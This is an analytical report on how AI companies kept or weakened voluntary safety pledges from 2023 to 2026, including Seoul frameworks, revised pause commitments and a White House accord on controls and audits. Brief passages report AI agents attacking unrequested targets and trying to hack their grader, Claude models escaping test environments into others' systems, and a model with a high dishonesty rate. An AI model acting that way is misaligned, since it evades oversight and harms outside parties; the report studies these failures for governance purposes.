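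Model weight security scored lowest, at 17 per cent in the abstract and 23 per cent in the results. The figure depends on whether Palantir gets no points or all three.

Red-teaming is the promise that most clearly restrains competition. The researchers found public evidence of internal red-teaming at seven of the 16 companies and external red-teaming at eight. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they had covered every danger on the list.

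### Why silence counted as failure

A company got a point only if its own published documents showed that it had met the criterion. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. A zero could therefore mean that the company had broken the promise, had kept it without saying so, or had published evidence that the researchers didn't find.

They defend this rule on the grounds that the companies made the promises in public and say they support transparency. The rule also treats companies alike, because each controls its own score by deciding what to publish. But only the promise to report on new models required the companies to publish anything. A company that does all 30 things but documents only 15 of them gets the same score, 50 per cent, as one that does only those 15 and documents them all.

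Companies have the best excuse for silence when the subject is security, since a detailed account of how they guard their model weights could help a thief. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each scored 67 per cent on their security promise, so companies can evidently publish something useful about it.

Other choices raised the scores. The researchers credited a constructive step even when the company also did something that undermined it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The scores could therefore overstate or understate how well the companies kept their word.

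The audits are most reliable for the promise to publish reports, because a company that publishes nothing has broken that promise. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had published safety evaluations of their flagship models. Some of the other 11 companies could reply that their models weren't powerful enough for the pledge to cover them.

The companies' own claims don't settle whether they kept their promises. Meta said it had kept the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave points only for information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its reward scheme for people who find security flaws but did not state that the scheme covered its AI systems. Anthropic did better by publishing a page that sets out what it has done on each commitment, which at least lets critics dispute specific claims.

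### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul pledge is easier to audit because it required a document by a fixed date. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, first compared three frameworks in August 2024. METR (2025) examined nine more that had appeared since. By then, four more companies had joined the original 16 signatories. The table combines these counts with the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

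| Published by March 2025 | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, by August 2024 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | None |
| Framework, after August 2024 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI (draft) | Magic, Nvidia |
| Something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
| No framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

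Ten of the original 16 companies had published a framework about a month after the deadline. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, was harsher. It found that ten of the 16 had not fulfilled the whole pledge, including Meta and xAI, which had published something. It gave six companies an F and its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic.

The deadline seems to have had an effect. Three frameworks appeared in the year before METR's first comparison and nine in the seven months after it. Some companies might have written one anyway, but the clustering around the deadline is better evidence that a pledge changed behaviour than any of the White House scores.

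After that the count stopped rising. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), an edition from December, still lists the same 12 companies. It records which elements their frameworks share:

- All 12 describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and how the company will update the framework.
- Eleven describe how the company will protect model weights.
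- Nine set capability thresholds. The exceptions are Cohere, Naver and Nvidia.
- Nine contain conditions for halting deployment. The exceptions are Cohere, Magic and Nvidia.
- Eight contain conditions for halting development. The exceptions are Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI.

The thresholds most often concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

These counts are generous because they treat halting conditions of very different strength alike. Microsoft's framework commits the company to "pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. Google DeepMind's framework gives examples of when a model's risk would be acceptable, including when the company judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate makes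 the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. METR counts all three as conditions for halting deployment. Everyone who signed in Seoul had promised such a condition, so a framework without one falls short of the pledge.

### OpenAI's escape clause

Under the Preparedness Framework it adopted in 2023, OpenAI would not release a model that it rated above "medium" risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), replaced this rule with two levels of capability. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old rating took safeguards into account, so OpenAI could also have released a dangerous model once safeguards had lowered its score.

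The new escape clause matters more. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI attached four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

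OpenAI argues that a rival's dangerous release raises the risk for everyone and leaves OpenAI's own safeguards less able to reduce it. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from one model, blocking the same request on another achieves little. Critics thought OpenAI was preparing to follow its least careful competitor. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against the race to build ever more capable AI, said the race to the bottom was speeding up.

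Both sides have a point. OpenAI's clause resembles the conditional promise that did best in the model by Han and colleagues, and such a promise can strengthen restraint if the rival knows it will lose something by being reckless. But OpenAI's clause does little to deter a reckless rival. If OpenAI loosens its safeguards, the rival loses some of its head start but doesn't have to add any safeguards of its own, and much of the harm falls on the public.

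The trigger also covers any frontier developer, including those that never signed in Seoul, so a non-signatory's actions can loosen a signatory's promise. OpenAI alone decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. Only one of the four conditions, the public announcement, would be easy for others to check. If several labs adopted such a clause, each could stay slightly more careful than the next most careful lab while standards fell across the industry.

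### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy consisted of promises that if a model reached a certain capability, the company would put a certain safeguard in place or stop. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic promised that if a model in training needed stronger security than Anthropic had, the company would "pause training" until it met the higher standard. It also promised to withdraw a released model or delete its weights if temporary measures couldn't control the risk.

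Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped Anthropic's core commitment to pause when the company couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. Anthropic instead promised to publish more about its models' risks, set out what the whole industry would need to do to keep risks low, and seek outside reviews of its safety case.

Gallagher's article on the Midas Project's findings, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes two explanations from inside Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

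Kaplan's reason describes a simple prisoner's dilemma, but Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had made a similar commitment in Seoul, promising not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their thresholds. If Anthropic had trusted that promise, it would have had less reason to abandon its own. Its decision suggests that one of the signatories best placed to judge the Seoul pledge didn't expect it to restrain the others.

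Karnofsky's reason is more interesting because it would apply even without rivals. A company that tests its own models and must stop if it finds a dangerous capability has a strong motive not to find one. Removing the requirement to stop makes it easier for the company to report honestly. Another solution would have been to keep the requirement and have someone else do the testing.

Gallagher cites two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who had predicted this in July 2024. They argued that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors wouldn't tolerate the cost. Defenders of version 3.0 say it does more than the old policy to build up outside auditing and prepare the way for legislation. Sceptics answer that an outside reviewer can warn Anthropic about a model but can't stop its release.

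The change may not breach the Seoul pledge, since Anthropic explained it publicly, as the clause on evolving approaches requires. But it shows that the clause offers little protection, because a lab can revise its own framework whenever it likes, whereas a party that has agreed to a joint code can't rewrite it alone in the middle of a campaign. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them since February 2026, though many of the revisions may be minor.

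### The Summer 2026 safety index

The broadest audit is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, which Tegmark chairs, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas, from testing to whistleblower protection. The evidence came from public material and a survey that five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area against an absolute standard, and the institute averaged their grades.

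| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Signed in Seoul? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | Yes |

Mistral ranked below DeepSeek, although only Mistral had signed the commitments in Seoul. The Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai to publish full frameworks more than a year after the deadline they had accepted.

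Its most important finding about the pledges is that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all "weakened or voided" promises to pause on their own as they approached their limits, in some cases by making the promises depend on what competitors do. The reviewers thought this had undermined safety frameworks in general. The institute recommends that Anthropic reverse the change in version 3.0.

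These four companies were also among the six highest scorers in the study of the White House commitments. The results are compatible. That study's evidence ends in December 2024, and the White House pledge never required anyone to pause, so a company could score well on testing and reporting while withdrawing a promise to pause.

The grades are less useful than the evidence behind them. The grades cover matters that no pledge mentioned, such as military work, and each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed. It also campaigns for strict rules on advanced AI, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their model weights,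 and said its customers can add the safety controls they need. The objection is fair for some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hadn't published a framework.

### Disputed releases at three labs

The Midas Project also campaigns for tougher standards, but each of its cases concerns a single release, so readers can compare what the company said with what it did. Gallagher describes three of these cases, from 2025 and 2026.

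In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project interpreted OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring, for a model with that rating, safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards. On page 29, it acknowledged that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

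OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant those safeguards to apply only if the model could also work independently over long periods. OpenAI said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, who both write about AI safety, read the text and concluded that it wasn't ambiguous. OpenAI's reading also has a practical problem, because it makes a safeguard depend on a test that the company can't yet run. No independent body existed to decide the question before the release.

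In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that the earlier evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. It later said that further tests had confirmed the model was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate report, which suggests that Deep Think had been running on the newer model. If so, the public used a new frontier model for seven days without a published evaluation. Google may well have done the tests in private, in which case its only fault was not publishing a report.

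The xAI case is less ambiguous. The company published a draft framework full of placeholders in February 2025 and a complete one in August, six months late. In the complete version, xAI said it wouldn't deploy a system that was dishonest at least half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that coding models act on their own, which arguably makes losing control of them a greater danger. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, had a rate of 49 per cent, just within the limit.

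In the OpenAI and xAI cases, critics relied on figures or admissions that the company had published. They would have had no such evidence against a lab that kept its scores private. Counting only known breaches therefore favours secretive companies, while treating unpublished results as failures penalises them.

### Five ways to fall short

| Type | Example | The company's possible defence | Is it a defection? |
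|---|---|---|---|
| Lateness | xAI's framework, six months late | The work took longer than expected | Yes, after the deadline |
| Silence | No public sign of internal red-teaming at nine companies | The company tests but doesn't publish | Unknown, unless it had promised to publish |
| Narrow reading | GPT-5.3-Codex | The wording doesn't cover this model | Depends on who interprets it |
| Rewriting the promise | Anthropic's version 3.0 | The company announced and explained the change | Not of its own policy, and arguably not of the Seoul pledge |
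| Open breach | Grok Code Fast 1 | The limit wasn't meant for coding models | Yes, on the plain wording |

Some developers were late in keeping their promises even before the Seoul summit. At a 2023 summit in Britain, four developers had agreed to let the government test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them hadn't yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). A signatory that misses a deadline can still catch up, as xAI did, but the White House commitments set no deadlines, so no developer could be late in keeping them.

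Open breach is the rarest of the five in these audits, probably because a company that writes, interprets and can amend its own promise seldom needs to break it openly. xAI's limit was the only promise here precise enough for a single number to show a breach. Companies with vaguer promises avoided that embarrassment, which gives every lab a reason to prefer vague wording. Anyone who tried to turn the frameworks into law, or into a new joint pledge like the accord of September 2026, would face the same problem.

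A company does the most damage to a pledge between rivals when it rewrites the pledge to withdraw a promise, because its rivals can no longer expect the restraint that might have led them to hold back too. If the company reports late or interprets the promise in a way others dispute, the promise still stands and others can demand that the company keep it.

### Which promises the companies kept best

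The theory predicts that rivals keep visible promises more often than hidden ones. The White House scores can't test this, because researchers who count only published evidence will always find less of it for hidden conduct. Securing model weights, which is mostly hidden work, scored lowest, but it might have done so even if companies had kept that promise. Rewards for reporting flaws are a better case because a company has to advertise them for them to work, yet eight of the 16 companies scored zero on that promise.

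The burden each pledge imposes explains more. All 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing information, which they could do by becoming members of a consortium run by a government institute. Only seven belonged to one that clearly shared information about risks, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had arranged to share non-public information with the government. Joining a forum takes little effort, whereas letting officials examine an unreleased model may delay its release.

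The promise to report on new models offers the clearest comparison. It covered both a model's capabilities and the company's safety evaluations, which are often published in the same document and are equally easy for outsiders to check. All 16 companies reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations. As Wang and colleagues remark, the market rewards reporting capabilities, since a description of what a model can do also advertises it. Safety evaluations cost money, and a bad result may put customers off. A future pledge could forbid companies to publish a model's capability scores before its safety results.

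## The slowdown pledges and the White House accord of 2026

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened their promises to pause unilaterally. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about how the industry might slow down together. Over the next five months, company leaders called for a slower pace, described what their own companies were doing and signed a joint accord at the White House, but only some of what they said and signed committed anyone to anything.

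| When | Who | What they did | Whom it committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 1,171 employees | Asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI | Nobody |
| September | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Proposed three steps | Anthropic, to the first step |
| Around the signing of the accord | Sam Altman of OpenAI | Said OpenAI sometimes chose not to train a model | Nobody |
| 29 September | Six companies and President Trump | Signed an accord on controls and audits | The six companies, without dates or penalties |
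| November | Amodei | Proposed principles for a law and reported Anthropic's first steps towards them | Nobody yet; Anthropic hopes to formalise the steps |
| 3 December | The same six companies | Agreed on deadlines | The six companies, voluntarily |

### A request from inside the labs

The employees worried that AI companies might soon automate their own research. Each AI system would then help to build a better one, and capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing this kind of research, so that it would be possible to slow it later. They didn't ask their employers to slow down.

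Their explanation of why the labs needed help matches the theory. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone at once. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

Some signatories had real influence over how fast their labs moved. *Pacing the Frontier* lists Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Jared Kaplan, who had defended Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, also signed. But they gave up little by signing, so the number of names is weak evidence of how many would accept a real limit. Candidates for the US Senate likewise sometimes proposed the People's Pledge without wanting it to take effect.

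A statement can still be useful if rivals learn from it what the others think. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another AI company, signed because it would help establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A researcher at OpenAI may be willing to slow down alongside Meta, but only if confident that people at Meta feel the same way. After July, each could see who at the other company had signed. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

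### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He thought calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, but two things had since persuaded him that companies needed to slow down.

One was that AI's growing ability to build its successors had sped up progress drastically since about the summer. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" scoring their work. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

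He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in this order:

1. Every frontier lab gives embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training methods.
2. Frontier labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
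3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible, given how hard it is to verify compliance.

Although the essay called for a slowdown, Anthropic committed only to the first step, promising to admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. It also called on governments to require the same of other labs. The second step, which includes the limits on speed, depends on the other companies and partly on government help with legal obstacles.

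Giving outside evaluators access to the training process does not by itself slow AI development, and it is a smaller commitment for Anthropic than the promise to pause that the company dropped in February. But it does make it harder for a lab to overlook dangers in its own models.

Although a slowdown was said to be urgent, Anthropic didn't start one by itself. Amodei's explanation is that coordination would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or the American lead in AI. The models of AI races only partly support this explanation. In Gan's simulation, a lab that slowed down alone still reduced the risk, though by much less than a common rule would.

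In Fudenberg and Koh's model of delayed deployment, a lab will hold back if the hazard is high enough, because racing would endanger the lab itself. Amodei's forecast about the swarm describes a serious and fairly near danger. His position therefore makes most sense if he also believes the world would be less safe with a rival in the lead than with Anthropic.

### The race to the top

Amodei thinks that one company's example can change what the others do, and he calls this process a "race to the top". In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described how it works in recruitment:

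1. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and becomes known for it.
2. Some job candidates choose Anthropic for that reason.
3. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so.
4. Those companies, which want to hire the same people, become much more interested in the practice.

He says the last step follows "almost without fail" once a few candidates have spoken up, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

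In terms of the prisoner's dilemma, a practice that attracts recruits raises S, the payoff to a lab that holds back alone, and lowers T, because a lab that skips the practice loses people to its rival. If S rises above P and T falls below R, each lab does better by adopting the practice whatever the others do, so the labs don't need a pledge.

This is plausible for practices that are visible and fairly easy to adopt, such as publishing a safety framework. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within a year of Anthropic's, before the Seoul deadline. They may have been copying Anthropic or responding to the same public concern. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he has an obvious interest in people believing the story.

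The argument is weaker for slowing down, because a lab that slows alone may lose its lead. Amodei concedes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic would have less influence over other companies if it slowed down, but speeding up would add to the problem he wants to solve. This explains why he would offer evaluators unilaterally but leave speed limits to an agreement. Companies can also copy a rival's retreat from its pledges.

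### OpenAI's unobserved pauses

OpenAI described pacing as something it was already doing. According to Altman, it included "sometimes not training a model".

A lab has more ideas than computing power, so it is always choosing not to train something. To tell whether OpenAI was holding back, an outsider would need to know which model it had put off, when it could have started and how long it waited. Altman's remark included none of these details. Such a pause is also almost invisible to rivals, so even if it was genuine, it gave them little reason to hold back in return.

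On the day of the accord, the public evidence about OpenAI did not suggest restraint. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the company announced several products at its developer conference designed to make AI more persistent, capable and independent. During Altman's speech, the New York Times published a report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

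Altman did announce one delay, but only to OpenAI's sale of shares to the public, which would wait until the company could "make confident safety decisions". Staying private may spare a company some pressure to justify extra months of testing. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also expect a return.

### The accord of 29 September

Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, summarised reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had pitched the accord at a state dinner for the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. French opposition parties had refused to endorse pledges drafted by their governing rival, but Meta's rivals accepted Zuckerberg's text, perhaps because President Trump supported it or because it required fairly little of them.

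The document's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes it at length. Companies that train and deploy frontier models promise four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should also keep models from hacking or accessing technical systems "in unintended ways".
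2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The wording about hacking was a response to real incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar cases.

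None of the four layers limits how fast a company develops AI. A company could train new models twice as fast as before and keep every promise, as long as its controls and auditors kept up. The accord counts as a pledge of restraint only because controls and audits take time and money that a careless rival would save.

The accord also leaves out the strongest promise that all six companies had made in the Seoul commitments, which was to hold back a model they couldn't make safe enough. It requires them to fix problems, but none of its layers requires them to stop training or hold back a model in the meantime. It does improve on the 2023 commitments by specifying who should check the companies' work.

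### Six signatories and two guests

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Reports on the December deadlines list Musk's company as SpaceX. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company, while Altman was the public face of its conference that day. One lesson from Nigeria's 2015 accord was that the main rivals should sign in person. Brockman is senior enough that the lack of Altman's signature may not matter, but it is a little easier for a chief executive to treat a promise as someone else's if he hasn't signed it.

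Nvidia differs from the other five because its main business is selling the chips they use. It benefits when any of them buys more computing power, so it could easily accept a pledge that did not limit the speed of AI development.

Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, Stan reported. Both had joined the pledges of 2023 and 2024, so their absence from the accord is less worrying than that of a developer that has promised nothing. But these two large competitors can skip the accord's audits without breaking their word.

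### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. He also compared it to a constitution, and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes him as adding that "it really is a form of protection". Courts usually enforce a constitution, but this accord created no new regulatory requirements. It also left unclear what would happen to a company that didn't comply, as The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) points out.

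Like most party codes, the accord binds its signatories only ethically. Some of those codes worked because rivals and voters could see a breach and punish it. Under the accord, auditors report their findings to a committee of the company's own board. If an auditor at one lab finds that the controls don't work, the other five labs may never hear of it, so rivals could take a very long time to detect a breach.

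The government might also penalize labs. On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Less than two weeks later the task force was telling labs to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

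The warning resembles the threat of regulation behind the American nuclear operators' institute, but it is less clear. The nuclear regulator could order a reactor to shut down, and everyone knew it. The AI companies can't tell what the task force would do to a lab that broke the accord, or whether it would act against one the president favoured.

### Deadlines without an end

For about nine weeks the accord had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the task force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, agreed on the following, as Stan reported from a White House statement:

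| Deadline | Promise | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company says it has one |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The published roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Little, unless the company publishes them |
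| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is keeping the accord | Little, and missing the date breaks no firm promise |

Some news reports, including Faisal's (2026) *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, describe the board meeting as compulsory. But Faisal adds that the White House used the phrase "will aim" for the measures in general. Under that wording, a company that fails to hold the meeting can say that it tried.

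Hiring an auditor is also much easier than passing an audit. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and receive the first report a year later without missing a deadline. Faisal notes that the controls must monitor how models behave in "critical areas" that nobody has defined, and that the companies have no deadline for fully implementing them. Each company can decide what counts as a "minimum" standard.

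The dates are still an improvement, since the Seoul deadline seems to have hurried several companies into writing a framework. The six signatories will probably have a team, an auditor and a roadmap to announce in January.

Several of them won't need to change much to do so. OpenAI already has an internal safety group, and Anthropic has invited outside evaluators in. The experience after Seoul suggests the greater danger is that companies will weaken their commitments later. Four of the six went on to weaken their promises to pause, and companies can also change roadmaps they write themselves.

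The companies will now deal with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, instead of separately. This gives them a regular place to meet, something that helped party leaders in Ghana and Namibia. Amazon and Microsoft, which didn't sign, may also hear about the work, since both were forum members when Wang and colleagues scored the 2023 commitments. The arrangement would be less useful if the government heard mainly what the industry had agreed to tell it.

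### Could a new model break these promises?

A signatory did not break the accord simply by releasing a new frontier model in October or November, because the accord places no limit on releases and its controls had no deadlines until December. Even under the new timetable, a company has until 31 January to put its minimum standards in place.

Anthropic had separately committed to admitting embedded evaluators. A release would break that commitment only if Anthropic had kept the evaluators away from work it had promised to show them. In November Amodei wrote that the company had begun working with such evaluators, so by its own account it had started to keep the promise.

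The call for a slower pace is harder to check against what the companies do, because they haven't set a baseline speed. Amodei expected progress to "still seem fast" under pacing. If AI can now speed up its own development, a lab could hold back a great deal and still release models more often than it did a year earlier. A gap between releases could come from a failed training run or a shortage of chips. The frequency of releases therefore doesn't show whether a lab has kept its pledge.

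Amodei may also have changed his view of what the labs should aim for. In January he said he would prefer a pause that every competitor joined. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The two statements are compatible if in January he meant a pause that included those states and he no longer expects one. Either way, rivals who hoped Anthropic would join a full pause now have less reason to expect it.

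A pledge that outsiders could check would need a number, such as a maximum increase in computing power from one model to the next, or a minimum period between the end of training and release. Amodei's November proposals, which come closer to this, set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The accord covers parts of the first three but contains nothing like the last two. Anthropic says it has taken voluntary first steps towards the whole framework, which it hopes to formalise over time.

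### The case for self-policing

Supporters of the accord see it as a way to make AI safer without slowing an industry that Trump says will eclipse the Industrial Revolution. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks wrote that they were "accepting responsibility" for safety, Basu reported. Huang argued that because "safety is how trust is earned", trust and innovation don't conflict.

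The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, was more measured. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called the accord a path towards a standard of self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but warned that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

This view has some merit. The companies know their systems far better than officials do, and they can change an internal control faster than Congress can change a law. The accord also provides for outside auditors, which the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme lacked in its first decade. But it lacks the strong regulator that the nuclear operators' institute could call on.

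A good safety record next year wouldn't show that the accord worked. The companies signed it after what Basu called the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet, and a period that bad would probably have been followed by a better one anyway.

### Demands for more, and suspicions about motives

Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start". Alex Pascal, of the Berkman Klein Center, wanted liability and regulation instead of voluntary promises. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of Americans taken about a week before the signing and reported by The Straits Times, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good. The poll therefore shows a demand for more safety but doesn't measure support for the accord. Trump seemed to leave room for further measures when he said he was considering a ten-person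 board to police AI tools.

Other critics distrust the people who call for a slowdown. In the headline of *Anthropic Armageddon*, the Washington Examiner says Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". Amodei acknowledges that his support for regulation has drawn accusations of hype and "regulatory capture", or bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to control.

The suspicion has some basis, because a speed limit that applies equally to everyone preserves each company's lead on the day it begins. The leader therefore gives up less than a company that was about to overtake it. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Basu described a leaked prospectus that set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

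But a proposal can be right even if it benefits the company that makes it. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed the July statement, and neither had an obvious reason to protect Anthropic's lead. Anthropic's commitment on evaluators burdens the company now, before any rival has to match it. If Anthropic lost the lead and still supported the same limits, that would be stronger evidence of its motives.

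Companies can also gain by avoiding regulation. The accord let all six companies promise safety with the president's approval and without a new regulator. A company could sign it whether it wanted to avoid a stricter law or prepare for one. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times, but the donation doesn't show that OpenAI bought a lenient accord.

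### The Chinese developers outside the accord

If American labs are limited, Chinese developers might use the time to catch up. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In November he welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Trump has been less willing to go further. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that he had rejected calls for cooperation despite progress at his summit with Xi.

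A hotline could help prevent false alarms, because one side could ask whether an attack by AI agents was deliberate before responding. But it wouldn't give either side a reason to slow down, since neither has promised the other that it would.

Chinese developers may still hold back for their own reasons. In early December, The News International reported in a headline that DeepSeek, which has signed none of the three joint pledges, was limiting its open-source models as fears about AI safety grew. Anyone can download and modify an open-source model, so limiting one gives up some users and influence. If DeepSeek keeps to those limits, the American labs will face a little less pressure from outside the accord, but they have no agreement that lets them rely on this.

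## Legal and technical analysis: how a pledge among labs could be checked and enforced

The six companies that signed the White House accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire an outside auditor. How much anyone else learns from the audits will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish, and on who pays them.

### Auditors, evaluators and government institutes

Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A lab could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls, or leave the worst risks out of the audit contract, and still keep its promise. Desai heads a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is correct.

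An evaluator embedded in a lab sees more than one working from outside. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that on 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic also gave them company hardware and office space, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

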